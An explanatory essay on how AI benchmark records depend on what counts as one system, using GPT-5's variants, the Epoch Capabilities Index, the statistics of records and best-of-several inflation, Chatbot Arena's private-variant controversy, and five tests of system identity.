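# What counts as a new system when judging whether an AI advance is a record

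## Records, jumps and the parts of an AI system

On August 7, 2025, the American company OpenAI released GPT-5, the successor to the language models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and reported record scores on several standard tests of AI ability. Researchers plot such scores by date to see how fast AI is improving, but first they have to decide which system each score belongs to. Developers issue dated updates to existing models, offer the same model with a setting turned up, and let other companies run copies on their own computers. Whether each of these counts as a new system affects how many records there are, who holds them and how large the jumps between them look.

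The name GPT-5 covered several models, and their scores on the same test differed widely. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) says that GPT-5 "sets a new record of 88%" on Aider polyglot, a test of code editing. OpenAI sold GPT-5 to developers in three sizes, and on that test the full size scored 88.0%, the mini 71.6% and the nano 48.4%. The mini and the nano both did worse than OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, which scored 79.6%. The mini beat the full size, 65.8% to 64.0%, on one of OpenAI's internal tests of following instructions.

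The full-size GPT-5 also had four levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation a model spends before it answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran all four on its index, which at the time combined eight tests. Its *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025) gives scores of 68 for the high setting, 67 for medium, 64 for low and 44 for minimal. The high setting produced 23 times as much text as the minimal one. GPT-5 on high was the best model the firm had tested, while on minimal it was about level with GPT-4.1, an older model that does no extended reasoning.

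GPT-5 also had a Pro mode, for which OpenAI ran more computation in parallel on each question. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports a record score of 88.4% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but only for Pro. In ChatGPT, "GPT-5" combined multiple models with a router, a program that checked each message and picked a fast model or a slower reasoning model to answer it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical document published with the release, lists the parts.

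| OpenAI's label | What it is | Where people could use it | Predecessor, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Fast model | ChatGPT; for developers as gpt-5-chat-latest | GPT-4o |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Smaller fast model | ChatGPT, after a user reached the usage limit | GPT-4o-mini |
| gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning model | ChatGPT; for developers as gpt-5 | o3 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Smaller reasoning model | ChatGPT, after the limit; for developers as gpt-5-mini | o4-mini |
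| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Smallest reasoning model | For developers as gpt-5-nano | GPT-4.1-nano |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | gpt-5-thinking with parallel computation | ChatGPT, on some paid plans | o3 Pro |

That makes five models, one named setting, and a router. Writers understandably disagreed about what kind of thing GPT-5 was. OpenAI called it "a unified system". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, uses GPT-5 as its example of a model and ChatGPT as its example of a system. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls it "a family of systems". The Safety Report's usage fits what developers bought, where "gpt-5" meant a single reasoning model, but it fits ChatGPT badly.

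Gizmodo reported that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped using the router to switch free users to a reasoning model automatically. But a single name in ChatGPT could still refer to more than one model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from late 2026, a user who picks "GPT-6" gets a model named GPT-6 Sol at every thinking level up to Extra High, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, at the level above.

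### How an AI system is built up

These variants arise at different stages of a model's development, which starts with an architecture, the plan for a very large calculation. The calculation contains billions of numbers, called weights, that training has yet to set. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, and often images and audio, through the calculation, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights after each error to bring the outputs closer to the data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model.

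Further training changes the weights again, usually with much less computation. Developers train the base model on worked examples, or they reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the right answer to a sum. OpenAI used this reward method, called reinforcement learning, to train GPT-5's reasoning models to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The developer saves copies of the weights throughout training. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is strictly a different model if "model" means one set of weights together with the architecture that runs it. Most checkpoints never leave the company. A release happens when the developer decides to offer one to other people, under a name and on a date.

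A developer can change a model after release without changing its name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a new checkpoint of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring had found more outputs with content flags. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast model in ChatGPT, to respond better to people in distress, and kept the name. Versions are models that a developer releases one after another under the same or nearly the same name. A product is whatever the developer sells or offers under a name, and it may contain several models and change over time, as ChatGPT's GPT-5 did. A generation is a group of versions that share a major number, such as GPT-4 or GPT-5.

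Two more kinds of variant start from a finished model. A fine-tune is made by training the model further, which changes its weights and usually takes far less computation than the original training. GPT-5-codex, which OpenAI optimised for programming in September 2025, is one example, and outsiders can fine-tune any model whose weights they can download. A port is the same model on other hardware, from another provider, or in another number format, such as one with fewer digits per weight to save memory. Its weights are unchanged except for some rounding. GPT-5, for example, was available both from OpenAI and through Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

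Nobody can test a model's weights on their own. A tester has to choose the settings, instructions and tools, and often adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its steps on a task. The system is the model plus everything run with it in a test, and the score always belongs to the system. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software repairs. For that run, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to verify its solutions thoroughly, though the prompt had not helped o3. OpenAI also left out 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions did not run reliably on its machines. Another laboratory could make other reasonable choices with the same weights and get a different score.

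### Benchmarks, leaderboards and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark, such as SWE-bench Verified, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A leaderboard ranks results on one benchmark, or on an index that combines several. A capability dataset gathers results from many benchmarks, with names and release dates, so that researchers can follow progress over years. An entry is one row in a leaderboard or capability dataset, with one name, one date and one score. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-5 four entries, one for each level of reasoning effort, which is how GPT-5 took both first and second place on the firm's test of reasoning over long documents.

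Single benchmarks quickly become too easy. When τ2-bench telecom, a test of customer-service work with tools, came out, no model scored above 49%. Two months later GPT-5 scored 97%, which left almost no room for the test to show further improvement. Two models are also hard to compare if they have no benchmark in common.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, avoids both problems by putting many benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Each AI model has an unknown capability C, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty D and an unknown slope α. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. The capabilities, difficulties and slopes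 are estimated together to best reproduce the whole table of scores. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the method can compare two models that have no test in common, much as exam boards compare students who sat different papers. Only differences in capability affect the expected scores, so the numbers on the scale are a matter of convention. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models. A single number cannot describe a specialist, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a model that is excellent in one field may get a low ECI.

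### Records and jumps

A record is a score higher than every earlier score in the same series. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index, so scores of 68 on the old and new versions belong to different series. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes a weighted average of nine evaluations, most of which were not in the 2025 version. A system can also hold the record in one series but not in another. In the month GPT-5 led the index, it trailed Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on both editions of the visual puzzle test ARC-AGI. GPT-5 scored 65.7% to Grok 4's 66.7% on the first edition and 9.9% to 16% on the second.

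A jump is progress ahead of the earlier trend, measured in the time that trend would have needed to make it. Its size is the new score minus the trend's value for that date, divided by the trend's yearly rise. Suppose the best scores in a series have been rising by 10 points a year, the standing record is 100, and the trend line is at 104 today. A new model that scores 101 sets a record but is not a jump, because it is still below the trend. A model that scores 119 is 15 points above the trend, which is a jump of a year and a half.

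A record need not be a jump, and a series that improves steadily will produce many records that are not. Artificial Analysis confirmed "a new high" for GPT-5 but added in the same post that the gain over o3 did not compare with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The two notions still depend on each other. Epoch AI publishes a dated list of the models that advanced the ECI frontier, with a linear trend for them. Adding or removing entries may change the trend, and with it the size of every jump measured against it.

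### Three choices behind every record

A list of records needs a unit of analysis, meaning what it counts as one entry. The unit could be a setting, a version, a training run, a product or a generation. Artificial Analysis counts settings. Epoch AI merges settings that share a model name and release date. Its frontier list has separate rows for o3 and o3-pro, which came out on different days, although OpenAI states that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3". OpenAI itself used two units in August 2025. It credited the GPQA record to GPT-5 Pro specifically, but did not repeat its safety tests for Pro, reasoning that Pro was gpt-5-thinking in another setting and that the existing results were good evidence for it. This is not necessarily inconsistent, because the right unit may depend on the question. Extra computation can raise a score a good deal without changing which requests a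 model refuses.

An entry can have many scores, and someone has to choose which one counts. OpenAI produced all the figures in its launch post at high reasoning effort, which it described there as "the upper bound of what a user might experience". Scores can also vary by chance from run to run. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and reports the average, whereas a less careful tester might run a model once or publish the best attempt. Epoch AI's averages have also differed from other testers' results for the same model, which it attributes to evaluation settings that those testers often don't report.

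In 2026, when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. This happened on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators had to choose between a "pure" score for Fable 5 and a "practical" one that included the refusals and Opus 4.8's answers.

Dating a system is often easy, though a single launch can have several dates. OpenAI gave Artificial Analysis access to GPT-5 before the launch, opened it to most ChatGPT users from August 7, and let business and university customers in a week later. A week hardly matters for a trend over several years, but updates under an old name can matter much more. OpenAI's launch post compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o as it stood in August 2025, after more than a year of updates. A chart that dated those scores to GPT-4o's original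 release in May 2024 would move some of the progress of 2025 back into 2024. ChatGPT's router is even harder to date, because OpenAI kept training it on users' behaviour and it therefore has no single date.

Forecasters depend on these choices most directly. Ho and colleagues projected AI capabilities three years ahead by extending the line through models that were the best available at their release, so their forecast was based on the list of record-holders. Developers use the numbers in safety decisions. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic applied the ECI method when it assessed its model Claude Mythos Preview under its own safety policy. OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to gpt-5-thinking, which meant deciding that the danger came from one model rather than from everything called GPT-5.

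Governments are still working out how to test AI systems. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a draft guide to testing both models and agent systems. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an association of public testing bodies, published its own advice in the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Regulators who want to attach a duty to "a new model" will also need to decide what counts as a new entry.

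The press usually adopts the developer's choice of unit. On launch day, SiliconANGLE (2025) correctly explained that GPT-5 was a hybrid that routed questions between two models, but then repeated OpenAI's 94.6% in competition mathematics as GPT-5's new best. That score came from the reasoning model alone, at high effort.

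## What a record is, and how more entries make more records

In mathematical terms, a record is a new running maximum. If the scores in date order are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, entry k is a record when xₖ is greater than every earlier score. The first entry counts as a record because it has nothing to beat, and a tie does not count.

The order in which entries are listed can change the number of records, even within a single day. GPT-5's four effort settings entered Artificial Analysis's index at the same launch, each with a different score. They could count as as many as four records if listed from lowest to highest, but at most one if listed from highest to lowest. A dataset therefore needs a rule for entries that share a date, and the simplest is to consider only the one with the highest score.

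### Records without any progress

Some records would appear even if AI were not improving at all. Suppose that n entries all have different scores and that every order of those scores is equally likely. Statisticians call such entries exchangeable. Entry k is a record if it is the highest of the first k. Each of those k entries has the same chance of being the highest, so the chance that it is the latest one is 1/k. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records:

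1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

For four entries the sum is about 2.1. It grows very slowly and, for large n, is close to the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58. The 264 models for which Epoch AI reports values would produce about 6.2 records on average if their order were random. The standard deviation is about 2.1, so any number from two to ten would be unremarkable.

If we split each of the 264 models into three variants and all 792 scores are independent, the expected number of records rises only to 7.3. If real scores behaved like this, counting variants instead of models would hardly change the number of records.

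The waits between records would also become very long. The entries after N, up to and including M, contain no record if the best of the first M entries is among the first N, and the chance of that is N/M. So after 264 entries, there would be an even chance that the next 264 contained no record.

### Rising scores and similar variants

AI scores do rise, and this makes extra entries add many more records. In the extreme case, every new model beats all earlier ones, so 264 models with one entry each set 264 records. If each developer instead releases three slightly different variants of its model, one after another and in no particular order of quality, the first variant always sets a record. The second beats the first half the time, and the third beats both a third of the time. That makes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83 records per model, and 484 in all. Splitting the models therefore adds 220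 records, compared with about one when nothing was improving.

Variants of one model also tend to score alike. Near-copies add more records than independent entries would, as long as they come out one after another. In the earlier series with no trend, if the three variants of each model differ only by tiny amounts, then whenever a model beats the old record, all three variants beat it, and they again produce 1.83 records on average instead of one. The total is 6.2 × 1.83, or about 11.3, compared with 7.3 for independent entries. Most of the additional records are set by tiny margins. If the variants score exactly the same, the additional records become ties and the total falls back to 6.2.

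| Assumption about the scores | Expected records, one entry per model | Expected records, three entries per model |
|---|---|---|
| No trend, all entries independent | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| No trend, variants almost identical and released in turn | 6.2 | 11.3 |
| No trend, variants exactly tied | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Every new model beats all earlier ones, variants almost identical and released in turn | 264 | 484 |

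Real series fall somewhere between these cases. Rounding also affects the number of records, because many tiny improvements become ties on a leaderboard that reports whole numbers. A count of records is therefore a poor measure of progress. The record score is a better measure because near-copies barely change it, but it has a different problem when the scores contain error.

### The best of several noisy scores

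A measured score is the true score plus an error that depends on which questions or judges the system happened to get. The standard error is the typical size of that error. If a developer tests several equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, that score is the one that error raised the most.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that reporting only the best score from several variants inflates the result on average, unless scores on the test never vary. Let F(x) be the chance that one variant scores x or less. The chance that all N independent variants score x or less is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The best score is therefore more likely than a single score to exceed x, so its average is higher.

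If the errors follow a bell curve, we can calculate how much the best score is inflated. On average, the best of two scores is 0.56 standard errors too high, the best of ten is 1.54 too high, the best of 27 is 2.00 too high and the best of 50 is 2.25 too high. If a developer tests 27 variants of equal quality and the standard error is 11 points, the best score will overstate their true quality by about 22 points on average.

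This assumes that the errors are independent. On a test with fixed questions they usually are not, because variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions. A developer cannot gain from an error that all its variants share by picking the best one. If any two variants' errors have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.46 would reduce the 22 points to 16, and 0.90 would reduce them to 7.

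Those two correlations come from five fine-tunes of one Qwen model, which Yang and Chen (2026) studied in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* They used two tests, MMLU with 14,042 questions and GSM8K with 1,319. Pooling all the questions gave a correlation of 0.90. But the leaderboard they were imitating gives each test equal weight, so the smaller test, where chance matters more, supplied about 91% of the random variation in the final score. The correlation for that final score was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when they treated whole MMLU subjects, instead of single questions, as varying by chance. So even with all the data, the right correction depends on how the leaderboard computes its score and on what one treats as chance.

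Developers rarely disclose how many variants they tried or how similar these were, so Yang and Chen calculate how many undisclosed variants a developer could have tried without undermining its published lead, for each assumed level of similarity. In their main example, 27 correlated variants require the same safety margin as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

They then examined 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models on six fixed tests, in which one model ranked directly above another. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as evidence of a real difference, even if the developer had tested nothing in private. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Of the three leads that were large enough, the third-place model's lead over fourth place no longer counted if the developer had tried three or more variants. A record set by a very small margin deserves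 the same suspicion.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The figures of 27 variants and 11 points come from a real leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their games. If two models have strengths βᵢ and βⱼ, the chance that voters prefer the first is 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)). Arena rescales the strengths so that a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 22 points about 53%. For a model that meets opponents of similar strength, the standard error of its score is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

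Singh and colleagues audited the leaderboard using data from 2 million of these contests, which Arena calls battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Arena removed unreleased models from the data it published, so the researchers looked for them on the live site. Between January and March 2025 they automatically collected 5,864 battles, using prompts that asked for each anonymous model's identity. They traced 64 private models to ten providers and could not identify another 14.

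Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before its Llama 4 release, and 43 counting the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories. According to the NeurIPS conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second. That entry was a version customised to please voters, as Arena complained in a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025).

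Private testing may also explain some quick changes of leader. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model took it on November 20, and another Google model took it back the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that one company is unlikely to finish two separate models in a week, so Google was probably testing several variants at once. A chart that counts every change of leader would show these as three events, while a chart with one entry per generation might show none of them.

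To measure the effect directly, they submitted two identical copies of their own model Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that the copies were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers also submitted two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The margins of error on the identical copies were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 for each score if they are the usual 95% margins. Two identical models would then differ by 17 points or more a little over a quarter of the time. So the gap between the copies was ordinary noise, but it put them four places apart because that part of the table was crowded. The 38-point gap between the two larger variants would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, which suggests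 that they really did differ in quality.

Singh and colleagues also simulated how much a developer could gain by testing more variants, but their paper reports the result inconsistently. A summary box in the May 2025 version gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text and an appendix give about 50 points from twenty. The NeurIPS abstract gives no figure for the gain. The box probably preserves a number from an earlier draft, since Arena objected to a gain of 100 points. The smaller figure is also more plausible. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require their measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while 50 points from twenty requires only 27. The one pair of real variants differed by 38 points, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 34. A single pair is weak evidence, but 34 is much closer to 27 than to 65.

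Private testing also gave developers more data. With three variants on the site instead of one, Singh and colleagues' share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they fine-tuned a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU score stayed about the same. They also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the remaining models' scores, because the rating method relies on a well-connected network of comparisons.

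Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that voters rarely saw one of the company's models. Their stake in the leaderboard might have affected what they chose to call unfair, but the vote counts and the experiments do not depend on it.

### What the organisers answered

Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that every provider could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since the start of 2025. It pointed out that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped. It also objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so a gain there does not show a gain on Arena. It estimated the inflation of scores at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes,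 fading to nothing as new votes come in.

The organisers' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation fails to separate luck in the votes from real differences between variants. The organisers argue that the leaderboard is working as intended when a developer uses it to find its best variant.

Singh and colleagues calculate in an appendix that the best of 50 identical variants would gain 17.7 points from luck alone after 3,000 votes. Their formula is an approximation that overestimates the gain for numbers this small. The exact expectation is about 14, not far from Arena's figure of 11. If the variants' true scores also differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the approximation gives a gain of about 56, while the exact figure is about 47.

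Only about 4 of those 47 points would be error. When variants differ by much more than the noise in the votes, the winner wins mostly on merit, so the chosen variant would really be about 43 points better than the average one. Singh and colleagues call the entire gain a bias and stress that it never disappears, however many votes come in. Arena has the stronger argument here, because the part that never disappears is a real difference in how much voters like the variants.

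That does not answer the complaint about fairness. A company that enters 27 candidates has an advantage over a company that enters one, because it can choose the candidate that Arena's voters like best. Entering many candidates also makes it harder to use the scores to follow progress over time. If true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, going from one candidate to 27 raises the best candidate's true score by about 40 points, though the average candidate is no better. This gain is real but hard to repeat, because doubling the number of candidates to 54 would add less than 6 points. Someone reading a chart of record scores cannot tell this gain from an improvement in the underlying models unless the developer discloses how many variants it tried.

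Arena has since changed its rules, but less than Singh and colleagues wanted. They had asked it to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on variants, for example three per provider at a time. The rules in force in October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, meet neither request. Providers may still test multiple variants before release "subject to our system's constraints", but the rules don't give a number. Each variant gets its own anonymous label and stays on the site until it has at least 1,000 votes or the provider withdraws it. Arena reports the result privately. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, had the same provisions.

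Arena's main safeguard is to label a model's score preliminary if the model was tested anonymously before release, until Arena has collected enough votes after the release. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to do this only for providers that tested more than ten models in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 post-release votes. The current rule covers every model tested anonymously before release but has no stated threshold.

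Fresh votes reduce the effect of luck because the developer did not use them to choose which variant to release. Picking the best of 27 equal variants with 1,000 votes each inflates the score by 22 points. If Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes and averages them with the original 1,000, about 7 points of inflation remain, while using only the fresh votes removes it all. But by the time the score settles, a record announced on launch day may already be in newspapers and other people's datasets.

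Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had also asked for. A provider that offers early access to a model on the site must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for October 2026 lists some entries with their effort setting, such as "Claude Haiku 5.5 (High)", so readers at least know what they are comparing.

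### A model of record progressions from 2023

Researchers have also tried to forecast how large the next record will be. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, wanted to know how often AI makes sudden large advances. The longest AI benchmark series in their data had only 14 records, so they began with speedrunning, a hobby in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible and the community logs every world record. They collected 1,731 records in 25 categories.

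The improvements shrank in a regular way, following a power law: the typical size of an improvement was proportional to the number of records so far, raised to a fixed negative power. They then applied the same idea to 1,552 improvements on 435 AI benchmarks, from data that ended in November 2021. For these they converted error rates into log odds, the logarithm of the error rate divided by the success rate. This puts a fall from 2% to 1% on a more equal footing with a fall from 40% to 25%. The equation for the improvement after record number t was

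log(improvement) = α + β log t + random error

The fitted averages were about −1.55 for α and −0.57 for β. On a benchmark where the best system gets 20% of the answers wrong, a typical first improvement would lower the error rate to about 17%. If the error rate were still 20% after ten records, a typical improvement would lower it only to about 19%.

To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and tried to predict it. The average error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a weak baseline, which predicted that the record would never change. A rival version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%, and the data don't show which version is better.

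Erdil and Sevilla also considered the random-order series from the start of this section, in which each entry is a fresh draw from the same pool. In such a series, the number of attempts needed to reach each new record grows by a factor of about 2.7. If attempts come at a steady rate, the gaps between records should grow just as fast. The real gaps, in both speedrunning and AI, were roughly constant or grew slowly. Economists have made models of this type fit by assuming that the number of attempts grows exponentially. Erdil and Sevilla were unconvinced, because a model can fit almost any series of records if both the pool and the rate of attempts can be chosen freely.

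They concluded that sudden advances are rare but possible. The random error in the equation is large, so at any point in a series, the largest improvement in the middle 95% is about 50 times the smallest. About one in 50 improvements should be ten times the recent size.

GPT-5's result on the customer-service test τ2-bench telecom provides a rough check on the model. If its 97% directly followed the earlier best of 49%, the improvement was about 3.5 in log odds, or 16 times the model's typical first improvement. Under the model, the chance of a first improvement that large is a little under 1%. This is only weak evidence against the model, since there are hundreds of benchmarks and OpenAI chose to publicise this one. Erdil and Sevilla's other finding, that AI benchmarks showed no sign of approaching a limit, has become outdated faster. A benchmark where scores near the maximum within months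 will never produce the 50 records over which one tenfold jump should appear.

The rate of one in 50 is also per record, so it depends on what counts as an entry. Suppose a developer releases a small, a medium and a large model a few weeks apart, each better than the last. A dataset shows three moderate improvements if each model has its own entry, but a single large one if the whole family shares an entry.

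## Five tests for whether two systems are the same

To count entries, researchers need a test for when two systems are the same. The test has to put each system in exactly one group, or there will be more than one correct count. Researchers, developers and regulators use five main tests, though they rarely write them out in full. For the launch of GPT-5, the tests give very different counts.

| Test | Two systems are the same if | Entries from the GPT-5 launch |
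|---|---|---|
| Name and date | the developer released them under one name on one day | Four, going by the names OpenAI gave developers |
| Full configuration | they have the same weights, settings, instructions, tools, scaffold and hardware | At least four for the full-size reasoning model alone |
| Weights | the same architecture runs the same learned numbers | Five |
| Pretraining run | their weights descend from one large pretraining run | Unknown, because OpenAI has not said which models share a run |
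| Product or generation | the developer sells them as one product, or gives them the same major version number | One |

Three of these tests are nested. Systems with the same full configuration must have the same weights, and systems with the same weights must come from the same pretraining run. Counting by weights instead of configurations, or by pretraining runs instead of weights, therefore can't increase the number of entries. Names and products depend on commercial decisions and don't fit into this order. OpenAI offered one underlying model as both o3 and o3-pro, and offered several models as GPT-5.

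### Name and release date

The ECI uses this test. Epoch AI merges results across a model's settings and across the companies that host it, keeping the highest score on each benchmark. Versions of GPT-4o released on different days stay separate. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get an entry.

Identifying systems by release date as well as name keeps a dataset from missing real improvements. Google released one version of its model Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2024 and another in September. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, Epoch AI lists the first at 4% and the second at 16%. A dataset that identified systems by name alone would have to drop one of these scores or date the second one four months too early.

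Taking the highest score on each benchmark causes a subtler problem, because the merged entry may describe a system that nobody could run. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini solved 19% of the problems on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, at medium effort but 17% at high effort. Its 82% on OTIS Mock AIME came from high effort, so a merged entry would combine scores from two different settings.

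The two-point gap on FrontierMath is also small enough to be due to chance. Keeping the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, as it did with Arena's private variants, so models with many settings get a small advantage over models with only one.

Epoch AI used to score some models separately at different settings. An earlier table gave GPT-5 an ECI of 150.00 at medium effort and 149.63 at high effort, and gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 one value with extended reasoning and another without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on September 29, 2025, was the newest model in that table. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which includes a model from November 18 of that year, has one value per model, so the change probably came in late 2025.

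Mordi reports in *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* that models with several settings had been counted several times, which distorted comparisons. The article is not a very reliable source, since it puts GPT-4 at around 110 to 120, while Epoch AI's earlier table listed the two versions of GPT-4 at 126 and 122. But Epoch AI gives a compatible reason in its own documentation: it wants to capture the upper end of each model's capabilities.

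The index's method is also a reason to merge effort settings, because Epoch AI gives each model a single capability score. If GPT-5 is one model, it can't have a different score for each setting. Epoch AI therefore has to decide what counts as one model before it can calculate any scores. The decision also affects other models, since Epoch AI notes that new entries can slightly shift the scores of existing ones.

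Anyone can check a system's name and release date, but a developer can change either without changing the technology. If OpenAI had launched o3-pro together with o3, as a setting of the same model, the ECI would have one entry where it now has two.

### Full configuration

Under the strictest test, two systems are the same only if everything that could affect a score matches. Artificial Analysis partly applies this test by giving each effort setting its own entry. Researchers who rebuilt the ECI in 2026 also scored each effort setting separately, whereas Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a single value regardless of setting.

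Splitting entries this finely leaves little data for each one. In the rebuilt index, the average test-taker had about six scores, and 94% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had no score. Epoch AI requires scores on at least four benchmarks for an entry, so splitting could exclude a model that has scores on eight. If testers ran two of those benchmarks at each of four effort settings, no single setting would have enough scores to qualify.

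The researchers had to restore some of the information they had lost by splitting. They also built a version of the index with four separate skills, which at first gave different results each time they ran it. To make the results consistent, they assumed that the effort settings of one release have related abilities and that each new release in a family tends to improve on the last.

They also assumed that the expected improvement grows with the time between releases, so a company that issues many small updates in a year is expected to make no more progress than one that issues a single large update. This is a sensible precaution for any index that counts versions separately, because it makes the results depend less on how often developers release updates.

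Applied strictly, the full-configuration test makes it almost impossible to compare results from different laboratories. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for its updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Under the strict test, the 65% and 55% scores come from two different systems. Testers often don't publish their prompts or temperature (a setting for how random the answers are), so nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly how the two differ. Most readers just want to know how good Claude 3.5 Sonnet is.

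### Weights

Anyone with two models' weight files can easily check whether they match by comparing a short fingerprint computed from each file. Changing even one number in a file almost certainly changes its fingerprint.

Software for managing models often works in a similar way. *Gypscie* (Porto, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives every model and dataset its own identifier, which stays the same on any machine. A project in Rio de Janeiro uses the system to track models that forecast heavy rain. The system also stores version numbers, but users decide whether one model is a version of another.

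Most leading developers keep their weights private, so outsiders have to take their word that two models are identical, as Arena does.

Checking whether two systems have the same weights can be too coarse a test for comparing scores. GPT-5 has the same weights at high and minimal effort, but its scores are very different. The test can also be too strict. A copy that stores each weight in eight bits instead of sixteen differs from the original in most of its numbers, though people usually call it the same model. Epoch AI's earlier table had an entry called "Llama 4 Maverick (FP8)", where FP8 is an eight-bit format.

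How someone made a copy is a better test of whether it is the same model than how close its weights are to the original's. A port counts as the same model because it is a conversion of the original, however many digits of the weights changed. If models instead counted as the same whenever their weights differed by less than some small amount, model A could be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C were too far apart, so the three couldn't be sorted consistently into groups.

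### Pretraining run

European Union law places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models", so officials had to decide what counts as a single model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the same company does to it afterwards, before or after release.

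The Commission chose this broad definition because the boundaries between models are hard to draw when developers round weights, merge the weights of several models and train models on each other's outputs. A company must keep its model's documentation up to date throughout the model's life. If the model is among the most advanced, the company must also keep assessing its risks. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under their timetable, it could impose fines from August 2, 2026.

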